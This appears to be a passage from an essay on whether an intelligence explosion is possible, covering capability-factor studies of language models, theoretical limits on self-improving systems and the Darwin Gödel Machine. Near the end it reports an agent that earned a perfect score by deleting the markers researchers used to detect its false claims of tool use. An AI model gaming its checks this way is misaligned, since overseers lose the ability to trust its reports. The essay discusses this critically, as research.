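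Trammell and Solomonoff are partly talking about different things. Solomonoff compares one large machine with many separate scientists, while Trammell's main concern is how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell says copies of a model would be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge. He expects this to raise the number who can usefully work at once without removing the limit. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

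### Explosion claims that don't need a scale

Some claims about an explosion require only a ranking of abilities and the dates when machines reach them. Suppose researchers set two standards in advance. The first is to beat the best human team at a ninety-day programming test. The second is to outperform tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a problem, as Genewein and colleagues require of a superintelligence. If machines meet the second standard eighteen months after the first, the gap is eighteen months whatever scale researchers use to measure intelligence. People could still argue about whether the standards are far enough apart to count as an explosion, but they would be arguing about how the tasks differ rather than about scores on a scale.

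A claim about faster progress can also be made without a scale of intelligence. Ord considers a case in which automation fits ten years of progress at the human pace into one year, and thinks this could be dangerous even if the curve of progress keeps the same shape. If the speedup began in 2030, machines in 2031 would be as capable as those that people working alone would have built by 2040. This claim compares the dates when machines reach the same capability, so it doesn't depend on what intelligence scores we give the machines built in between.

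It does assume that automated research would produce roughly the same series of machines, only sooner. If automated research produced systems that were much better at mathematics and worse at conversation, they might not match anything human researchers would have built. Researchers would also have to estimate how progress would have gone without automation, because nobody could observe it.

Singular growth is also largely independent of the scale, but it is much harder to test. Suppose the *n*th turn of one loop takes 1/*n* years, and the *n*th turn of another takes 1/*n*^1.01 years. After a hundred turns, the loops have taken 5.19 and 5.08 years. The second completes infinitely many turns in about 101 years, and the first never does. We could not realistically tell which loop we were in by measuring the first hundred turns. The difference would hardly matter, because the first loop would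 complete more than 10⁴³ turns in 101 years.

Ord concludes more generally that data from a finite period cannot prove or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about how the curve will continue. He still counts a more than 1% rise in the rate of progress for each 1% rise in *A* as some evidence for an explosion. This test works best for quantities with a natural unit, such as labour, because the result for an intelligence score can change with the scale used.

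Generation times are easier to measure, since a company only has to define what counts as a generation and time it. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long each new model takes to train, both in the initial training and in the later stage where it learns from tasks with checkable answers. If these times stopped falling, progress could still be very fast, but it would not be heading towards a singularity while they stayed level.

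Trammell proposes testing the value of extra labour by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Over a long project, progress may slow because the agents get in one another's way or because the easy improvements run out. Comparing groups over the same short period helps separate these explanations. Researchers could then see how many agents it takes before new ones mostly repeat work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

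*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also favours targeted experiments. It argues that current claims rely on weak data and badly specified models, and finds suggestive but very uncertain evidence that software research has increasing returns. One commenter doubted this approach and wanted researchers to study what prevents machines from doing the real work of AI research, such as their need for large amounts of data and their difficulty learning on the job. Both kinds of study seem necessary, because an experiment on NanoGPT could show that a thousand agents improve a training program faster than ten do without showing whether any of them could do the other tasks that building a better AI system requires.

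## Do machine abilities rise together?

An AI system that becomes better at improving a training program may or may not also become better at medicine, law and translation. Scott Alexander defended the word "intelligence" by arguing that people's abilities tend to correlate. Psychologists developed methods for measuring how strongly they correlate, and several researchers have now applied them to language models.

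### How a single factor comes out of test scores

Suppose a hundred students take tests in vocabulary, arithmetic and map reading. A researcher puts the scores on a common scale by measuring how far each one is from its test's average, relative to the usual spread of scores on that test. She then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise exactly in step and 0 if they have no tendency to rise together.

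The first component in a principal component analysis is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from student to student. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component weights the tests equally and accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the total variance, the standard measure of how much scores differ. With three tests, that is 80% if the correlation is 0.7, and it would be a third if the tests were uncorrelated. The second component accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on.

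Factor analysis is similar, but it treats each score as the sum of a part shared with other tests and a part specific to that test, and it looks for factors behind the shared part only. So a factor may explain 75% of the shared variance but less of the total. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often run the same calculation on random numbers and keep only the factors that are larger than those the random numbers produce.

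### What g shows about people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a general intelligence, *g*, was responsible. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarises the evidence since then. The first component of people's test scores typically explains 40–60% of the variance. When psychologists extract *g* from different sets of tests, the results correlate above 0.95. *g* also predicts people's health and how well they do in education and at work.

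So g is a real regularity, but there may be no single capacity behind it. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap between tests could produce the same pattern. If everyone had a hundred small, unrelated abilities and each test drew equally on fifty of them, chosen at random, two tests would share about twenty-five abilities and their scores would correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component would explain about 55% of the variance, as much as in real data, although nobody would have any general ability. Oldenburg and colleagues note that realists and pluralists about intelligence disagree over how to interpret g, much as they disagree about machines.

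Another limitation is that g describes differences between people, not what happens when one person improves. If a school tests pupils aged six to sixteen at sprinting and throwing, the two scores will correlate strongly, because older children are better at both. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation will be much weaker. And a ten-year-old who trains only as a sprinter probably won't throw much further. Studies of language models have both problems, because they mix old models with new ones and because they measure differences between models, while an intelligence explosion is a claim about improvement.

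### One large factor in language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* that until about 2023 there were too few capable language models for this kind of analysis. They studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. According to Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, comprehension was the largest factor and explained 33% of the shared variance. It also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, a measure of its size.

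In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) instead found one general factor behind nearly all the abilities tested, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and knowledge. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, but the gains shrank as models grew. They thought "achievement" might describe their findings better than "intelligence", because the models showed a lot of learned knowledge but little sign of being able to solve unfamiliar problems.

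Those models were much weaker than today's, but later studies also find one dominant factor. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis of its data from benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the website Artificial Analysis. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used that site's scores as of 6 July 2026, and Krakauer collected published scores for models released between 2019 and 2025.

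| Study | Models and tests | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, on tests created since 2023 | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 tests | 79% |

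Most of these percentages are higher than the ones for people, but this doesn't show that machines' abilities are more closely connected than ours. Krakauer's 90% comes from only five tests, and any five tests would give at least 20% even if they had nothing in common. Two of the studies use the same website, so they are not independent. Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from the scores it had, which could make the tests look more alike than they are.

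The number of factors depends on the rule for keeping them. Zhu mentions a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that used a different rule and found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. In Zhu's own data, the usual comparison with random numbers left only one factor, so he also tested the factors by prediction. For each of four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work, he hid the results and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and a prediction from three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors lost their advantage when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. One number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, though probably not all of them.

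### An index that assumes one factor

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start by assuming that each model *m* has a single capability, *C*ₘ. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty, *D*_b, and a slope, *α*_b, which says how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score about 88%, and a model two units below should score about 12%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Researchers can then compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link those tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

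They acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything a model can do. The method would give every model a capability score even if its abilities were unrelated, so the evidence for a common factor is how well the predictions fit. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The errors also had a pattern. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

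Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In *The Epoch Brief* that November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. If a machine became superhuman at designing AI systems and nothing else, the index might barely reflect it.

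### Newer models are better at almost everything

In all these samples, newer models tend to do better on every test, like the older pupils in the school. Epoch AI gives this as one reason benchmark scores correlate so strongly. Some of its data cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way.

Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting the score expected from each model's release date, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu made the same correction, the first factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but his sample was so small that the true change could be anything from a slight rise to a fall of 33 points. Kearns corrected for model size instead, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the common factor remained in each case.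 Correcting for date may also remove too much, because it subtracts any real rise in general ability over time.

Krakauer thinks the common factor peaked and then weakened as companies released models specialised for reasoning. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024. With so few models in the later group, one unusual model could change the result. When he added models one by one to a single sample, the share stayed above 90%.

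He also looked for specialisation by removing the first component and checking the remaining correlations. Seven of the ten pairs of tests were then negatively correlated, and the average correlation was −0.24. But the subtraction alone would produce a similar average. The first component weights his five tests almost equally, so removing it is like comparing each of a student's marks with her own average. If she is above her average in some subjects, she has to be below it in others. With five tests that vary about equally, this forces the average correlation to −0.25. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. They include competition mathematics with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks, though again this comes from only 19 models.

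### Leading on one test and trailing on another

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis found a second, much smaller component, barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and mathematics. The component was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

The pattern has partly persisted. In May 2026, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that Claude models still did better on software benchmarks than their overall scores suggested, but that their shortfall in mathematics had nearly closed for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra had the higher overall score (166 to 164) and set a record of 170 in mathematics,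 but it scored lower than Fable in software engineering (164 to 167).

Neither model is better at everything, so which one is more intelligent depends on how much mathematics and software count. But the differences are small compared with progress over time. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimate for the best models, three points is roughly two to three months of progress. A general ranking may therefore mean little for rival models from the same month, though it is still informative when comparing this year's models with those of three years ago.

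Some unevenness doesn't show up in benchmarks of this kind. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that a later version of Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what a user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

A common factor among language models is also weak evidence of how they compare with people. Epoch AI's scores reflect how hard a task is for AI systems, not for people. Many models have answered advanced science questions better than most people can while failing at visual puzzles that most people find easy. If all the models shared such a weakness, it would not affect the correlations between them. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and others proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence that would take such a weakness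 into account. As Krakauer describes it, a machine must match or exceed both the versatility and the proficiency of a well-educated adult, so one with a very high average score could still fail to qualify.

### Why the abilities might go together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at all sorts of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and models improve at everything because customers want them to and developers pay for all of that work.

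The contingent world can produce just as strong a factor. Suppose three companies build models, and work on one ability does nothing for the others. The first company spends one million dollars on each of mathematics, programming and translation, the second spends two million on each, and the third spends three million on each. If scores rise in proportion to spending, the models will rank in the same order in all three subjects, and a single factor will explain all the differences between them. But if the third company then spends its whole budget on programming, its model will stop improving at mathematics and translation.

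Another possible explanation is that the benchmarks resemble one another. Many pose a problem in text and have an answer that a computer can check, so any model that is good at following written instructions has an advantage. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its single factor partly as a defect in the tests, since many of them seem to measure the same thing. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, so resemblance makes some difference, but scores correlate fairly well even across categories. However, the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and scores on a test of surgery or diplomacy might correlate with these much less.

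AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while language models trained to predict text from the internet soon outperformed specialised systems at many language tasks. How far an improvement spreads therefore seems to depend on the training method, and a common factor among present models is evidence only about the methods that produced them. An automated research programme aimed only at better AI research might use different methods and produce systems with much more uneven abilities.

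Even if no common factor makes machine abilities rise together, a narrow explosion could become a broad one. Machines that excelled at AI research could collect data and design training for medicine, then for law. This would probably take longer in fields such as medicine, where results arrive slowly. Without a common factor, the claim that machines will far surpass people at everything needs evidence about each important ability.

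### What would settle it

The most direct test would be an experiment on two copies of one model. Researchers could give both the same amount of extra training, one on programming alone and the other on the original mixture of subjects, and then give both new tests in diagnosis, negotiation and map reading. If the programming copy improved about as much as the other on nearly all of these tests, that would be good evidence for a deep common ability. If it improved only at programming and closely related tasks, the correlations among existing models would probably be due to what developers choose to work on. Comparing different companies' models can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in many other ways.

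Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether models' scores on it fit the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks are unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the known examples could make models' abilities look more uneven than they are.

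If machines start to run AI research, observers could check whether their other abilities keep up. A sudden leap in software engineering with no change in the trend elsewhere would be evidence against a common ability, while a similar leap across subjects the machines had not worked on would be evidence for one. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* has separate indexes for mathematics and software, but it scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They could therefore reveal a sudden jump but not a slow divergence, which researchers could detect only by comparing results on the tests themselves.

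They would also need to know what each model had trained on. The published scores don't show whether Claude improved in mathematics as a side effect of getting better at programming or because Anthropic began training its models harder on mathematics.

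## Can a system design one better than itself?

It matters whether gains in AI research spread to medicine or law only if those gains continue. Machines can't keep producing them unless a machine can design something better than itself. Some people find that idea contradictory because they think a maker must fully understand what it makes. The logician Kurt Gödel wrote that a creator necessarily knows all the properties of its creatures, since they have only the properties it gave them.

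In the late 1940s, John von Neumann worked on a similar puzzle. Machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, as a lathe is more complicated than the bolts it makes, yet living things had produced ever more complicated descendants. Zhang and colleagues describe his solution, an imaginary machine made of a builder, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes all three. The builder assembles whatever a tape describes, and the copier duplicates a tape without interpreting it. The controller gets the copier to duplicate the tape and the builder to make a second machine from the description, then attaches the copy to the new machine. The new machine is as complicated as the old one and can reproduce in the same way. If a random error in the tape adds something useful, later generations inherit it.

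So a maker doesn't have to be more complicated than what it makes. But von Neumann's machine has no way to separate good errors from bad ones, and most random changes to a complicated machine will break it. A designer has to choose between changes, either by proving in advance that one will help or by trying it out. Computer scientists have found many limits on what programs can work out about programs, and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed those that affect self-improving software. The results that look worst for an intelligence explosion apply to designers that only make changes they can prove will help.

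### Rewriting only after a proof

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. Its axioms, the assumptions from which it proves things, describe its hardware, its own initial code, its rewards and whatever its builders know about its surroundings.
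3. Its utility, *u*, is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. Time spent searching for proofs uses up some of that life.
4. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that *u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(don't switch at time *t*).
5. If it finds a proof before time *t*, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The proof only has to show which option is better, and that can be easy. Suppose the machine has a trillion steps left and will spend half of them on one subroutine. A rewrite that takes a million steps to install and doubles the subroutine's speed would save about 250 billion steps. If saved steps can only increase the reward, the machine can prove that switching is better without calculating how much reward it will get.

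Schmidhuber proves that such a machine won't seize the first small improvement if it would do better by waiting for a larger one. The machine compares switching now with not switching, which includes continuing to search and therefore everything the search would find later. If waiting were better, the machine could not prove that it should switch now. His proof assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still describe the world wrongly, and then a proved improvement may make things worse.

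The Gödel machine is a consistent description of a system that improves itself, which answers the charge that self-improvement is contradictory. It doesn't show that the improvements would be large. Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, or can't prove in the time it has. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry us, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people improve programs every day without proving anything about them, by running the new version and checking the results.

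### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

A designer that insists on proof has a further difficulty if its successor will also rely on proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Imagine a machine that controls a dam and opens a gate only after proving that this won't flood the town. It considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't check in advance every decision the successor will make, so it needs a general argument:

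1. The successor will open a gate only after proving that this is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So the successor will open a gate only when this is safe.

The second step seems harmless, since the machine relies on the same axioms itself. But it can't prove that step, for a reason that the logician Martin Löb discovered in 1955. Let *T* be a proof system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □φ mean "*T* proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

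If *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

*T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. If *T* could prove this for "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1. The machine can therefore endorse its successor's conclusions when it can already prove them, but it can't endorse the successor's proofs in general.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to *T* as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that *T* doesn't prove φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "φ is false" causes a contradiction only if *T* proves φ. So the enlarged system is inconsistent, which means *T* proves φ.

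The parent could avoid this problem by having stronger axioms than its child. If it assumes that everything *T* proves is true, it can approve a child that uses *T*. But the child lacks that assumption, so it can approve only a child of its own with still weaker axioms. If the first system had ten such assumptions, each about the system below it, every generation would have one fewer than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this loss but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

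The obstacle arises only if an agent demands certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The machine at the dam could estimate that its successor will be wrong about one gate in a million, compare this with its own slower and less reliable work, and hand over the job. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would keep their properties from one version to the next, but the paper sketches some results of that sort for agents that maximise expected utility.

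### Alexander's descending ladder

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), the logician Samuel Allen Alexander proved that under certain conditions a machine always ranks above any machine it creates, and he took this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. His *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) gave a less technical version of the argument and explored an exception.

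He ranks machines by ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after all the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. You can keep moving up the ordinals forever, but you can only move down a finite number of times. For example, the first step down from ω must be to a counting number, such as a million, which leaves at most a million more steps.

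Some computer programs can serve as names for ordinals. A program that prints nothing names 0, and a program that prints only that program names 1. A program is a valid name if everything it prints is a valid name, and it names the smallest ordinal above all those whose names it prints. A program that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names ω. A machine's score is the smallest ordinal above all those for which it knows a name. A machine knows a name if, when told to spend eternity listing everything it knew, it would list the fact that the program is a valid name.

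Suppose machine X creates machine Y, knows Y's code, and knows that Y is truthful, meaning that everything Y knows is true. The proof then runs:

1. Because X knows Y's code, it can write a program P that prints every ordinal name Y would ever list. X doesn't need to run P.
2. Because X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that everything P prints is a valid name.
3. So X knows that P is a valid name too. The ordinal that P names is Y's score.
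4. X's score is above every ordinal for which it knows a name, so it is above Y's.

If each machine in a chain creates the next in this way, the scores keep falling, so the chain must end. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin Law, Darwin's principle that no organism fertilises itself for endless generations without occasionally crossing with another.

The theorem needs strong assumptions: the machines never believe a falsehood, they know every logical consequence of what they know, and they have unlimited time. The parent must also be certain that its child is truthful. Alexander considers the objection that a machine could print a copy of itself, which would have the same score. He replies that a truthful machine that knows its own code can't also know that it is truthful, so it can't know this about the copy. His theorem therefore allows a machine to create its equal, as long as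 the machine isn't certain that its equal is truthful.

Alexander's score also leaves out most of what people mean by a better machine. He says that a child might be faster than its parent and better at solving problems, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a more fitting name for what he measures. An intelligence explosion also doesn't need an endless chain of machines. A machine with a score of ω could have a million generations of descendants, each with a lower score than the last but better at designing chips.

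He anticipates the objection that a child can learn things its parent never knew. He answers that someone could tell the parent everything the child has observed, and the parent would again rank higher. But this compares the child with a better-informed parent, not with the parent that built it. In one of his own examples, a machine learns of a very large ordinal because it trusts a mathematics professor, so a child with a good teacher could outrank a parent that never had one.

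The exception is collaboration. Suppose X and X′ each write half of Y's code, keep their own half secret from the other and trust the other to do the job properly. Neither knows the whole code, so the theorem doesn't apply and Y may outrank both. But if one machine created both X and X′, and could have inferred Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, then Y ranks below that machine. Ten thousand copies of a single model may therefore not count as independent designers, whereas models from rival companies might.

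Alexander infers that machines may need to collaborate to keep reproducing, and that people could limit their reproduction by building only one. But his theorem restricts only lineages in which every machine is designed by a single parent with complete knowledge of its child. Two engineers would be unlikely to write a better program by hiding their code from each other, so it would be strange for progress to depend on secrecy. A lone parent can escape the restriction just as well by being less than certain about its child, as real designers nearly always are.

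### How hard the next improvement is

Even a designer that doesn't need certainty may find improvements harder and harder to make. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom expressed this as a ratio, which Sebastian Benthall takes as his starting point in *Don't Fear the Reaper*:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

The left side is the rate at which a system's intelligence, *I*, increases. *O* is optimization power, the effort put into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. If the system contributes to the effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

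Benthall points out that recalcitrance may rise with intelligence, for example because a system makes the easy discoveries first. Suppose *O* = 2*I* + 10. If *R* is always 10, the rate of growth rises from 3 when *I* is 10 to 201 when *I* is 1,000. If *R* = *I* + 10 instead, the rate rises only from 1.5 to 1.99, and it never reaches 2. (Bostrom gives no units for any of these quantities, so the numbers only illustrate how the ratio behaves.)

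To find out whether recalcitrance is high, Benthall examines one task, prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. His ideal predictor uses Bayes's rule. It starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before it sees any data, and raises the probability of the hypotheses that best predicted what it then sees. He finds four ways to improve such a predictor:

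- **Accuracy.** It can apply the rule more exactly, but never better than perfectly.
- **Speed.** It can find faster methods, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **The prior.** It can't improve this by intelligence alone, because the prior is by definition whatever it believed before learning anything.
- **Data.** It can gather more or better data, but for this it needs access to the world.

Benthall concludes that a system can't set off an explosion just by rewriting its own algorithms, and that policymakers should pay more attention to who controls data. The conclusion is too strong even for algorithms. Today's systems could still be far below the upper limit. No computer can come close to applying Bayes's rule exactly to most interesting problems, so approximations may have a great deal of room to improve. A designer can also use what it has learned to give its successor a better starting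 point than it had. Benthall would count this as using data, but the successor would still be a better predictor.

Like Heylighen's argument about the brain in a vat, Benthall's has little force against a machine that can run experiments or order new chips, unless doing so also becomes harder. Benthall admits that without a model of the machine's surroundings, he can't say how hard data are to get. He also argues only that an explosion is unlikely, and his own equation describes one without contradiction when recalcitrance is constant.

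### The introspection threshold

Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could make more complicated ones. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement. They suggest that a program crosses it when it becomes capable of introspection. By this they mean that the program recovers its own source code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes a modified version, not that it has anything like human self-awareness.

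A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that there are programs like this. For any computable procedure *f* that turns every program into another program, there is some program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. If *f* turns each program *x* into one that prints *x*, then *e* prints its own code. Zhang and colleagues use a procedure that simulates, scores and modifies *x*, so the resulting program does all this to itself. They then prove several things about such programs:

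| What they prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| An introspective program can turn itself into any program whatever in a finite number of steps | Whether the steps are improvements, since the proof uses a scorer that accepts every change |
| A self-contained program that can make any chosen edit to itself must hold a description of itself and a means of reading it | Programs that get their code from outside, for example by opening a file |
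| No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program meets a given standard of performance | Whether a test can compare two particular programs |
| With a proof checker as its scorer and a proof searcher to propose changes, an introspective program is equivalent to a Gödel machine | How often it would find a change that it could prove useful |

The second result also relies on the assumption that a program changes itself by writing out a complete new version. A program that altered one line of its own file wouldn't need a description of the rest.

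Zhang and colleagues present the threshold as a conjecture. They propose that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with the introspective design, though this design wouldn't guarantee better performance. They see no evidence that current language models have crossed the threshold, citing studies in which models that revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, or got worse when nobody told them whether their answers were right.

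A simpler explanation for the results of those studies is that the models may have lacked reliable feedback rather than a description of themselves. A student who marks her own homework without an answer key will soon stop improving, however well she understands how her mind works. Even if the conjecture is true, it applies to a program that sustains its own improvement, not to a collection of services like Drexler's, in which programs improve one another.

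### Trying changes instead of proving them

In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and three colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each a scaffold for a language model. At each step, the system picks an agent from the archive and has it examine its failures and rewrite its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, but weaker ones stay in the archive because a later success may descend from them.

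After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better tools for editing files and had started to generate several solutions and choose between them. The gains were smaller in a comparison run where the first agent wrote all the changes. This suggests that later agents were better at making improvements as well as at solving the test problems, though the two skills are similar, because rewriting an agent is itself a programming task.

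In this case, programs did produce better programs, at least by the standard of these tests. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem or Alexander's, because none of the agents proved or knew that its successor was reliable. They wrote plausible changes, and the tests showed which ones were good.

The loop was also narrow. The agents relied on a fixed language model for most of their reasoning and improved only the software around it. People chose the tests and wrote the procedure for picking parents. In the paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues stress this dependence on outside benchmarks and say that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. The comparison run is some evidence against a claim that strong, but 80 rounds with a fixed model fall far short of an intelligence explosion.

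Tests can also mislead. In one experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' program used to detect these false claims. Useless changes can also pass a test by luck. If a system tries a thousand of them and each has a 1% chance of passing, it will accept about ten. Further tests can catch most of these, but they take time and computing power, and they won't help if every test has the same loophole.

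Two later systems change how agents are tested. The Huxley Gödel Machine rates an agent by estimating how well its line of descendants will do, because an agent with a mediocre score may have excellent successors. Chalmers makes the same distinction between G, a system's own score, and G′, the score of the best system it can create. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob and colleagues described in 2026, lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but only within limited periods so that the standard doesn't shift constantly. Tests that improve may be harder to outgrow or cheat, but someone still has to check that a better score on the new test means a better system.

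None of these results shows that it is contradictory for a system to design a better one. Löb's theorem and Alexander's rule out some ways of being certain about a successor, but a designer doesn't need that certainty if it can tell often enough which of its attempts worked. When a program repairs software, a computer can run the repaired code to check it. It is much harder to test whether a machine has chosen the right research project for the next five years.

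## Does the improvement loop need a unified agent?

A machine that planned five years of research would have to remember what it had tried and judge new results by a consistent standard, so it is natural to imagine one agent with one set of goals doing this work. Drexler's services model has no such agent, but in 2019 it was largely a forecast. Researchers have since measured how unified language models are, and AI companies have begun to report how much of their own research the models do. If models without a single lasting set of goals already help build their successors, the improvement loop can run without a unified agent, at least at its present pace.

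### What to count as one AI

Suppose you ask Claude for a soup recipe while someone else asks it to repair a program. Both conversations use the same *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produced. But they may run on different processors, and neither affects the other. "The AI" could mean at least four things here.

| Candidate | What makes it one | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are a single set of numbers | When nobody keeps a copy |
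| A running copy | It is one program running on particular processors | When an engineer shuts it down |
| A conversation | The model reads the same growing text at every step | When the user stops |
| A group of agents | They exchange messages and share a task | When the task ends or someone disbands them |

"An AI" can mean a single conversation, a model's weights, or a company's group of agents. The corresponding things in a person are bound together, but in a machine they are separate, and which one we mean affects whether an AI can be said to improve itself. Suppose a thousand conversations with one model produce the code that a company uses to train the next. None of the conversations improved itself, since they all ended before the new model existed. The old weights didn't improve either, because the company replaced them. But the company's group of agents did get better, as a football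 team can by replacing its players.

These descriptions all fit the same events, and in each of them the old model helped to produce the new one. So people can agree that there is a lineage without agreeing on what counts as one AI. Claims that "the AI" has a goal or a memory need more care, because a group may keep records that none of its conversations can access. Some studies of unity compare separate conversations with the same weights, some compare repeated attempts at one task, and others look inside a single step of calculation.

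### Do models have one set of preferences?

If a model acted from a single set of goals, we would expect its preferences to stay the same from one conversation to the next. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this on 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They swapped the order of the options so that a model that always picked the first would show no preference.

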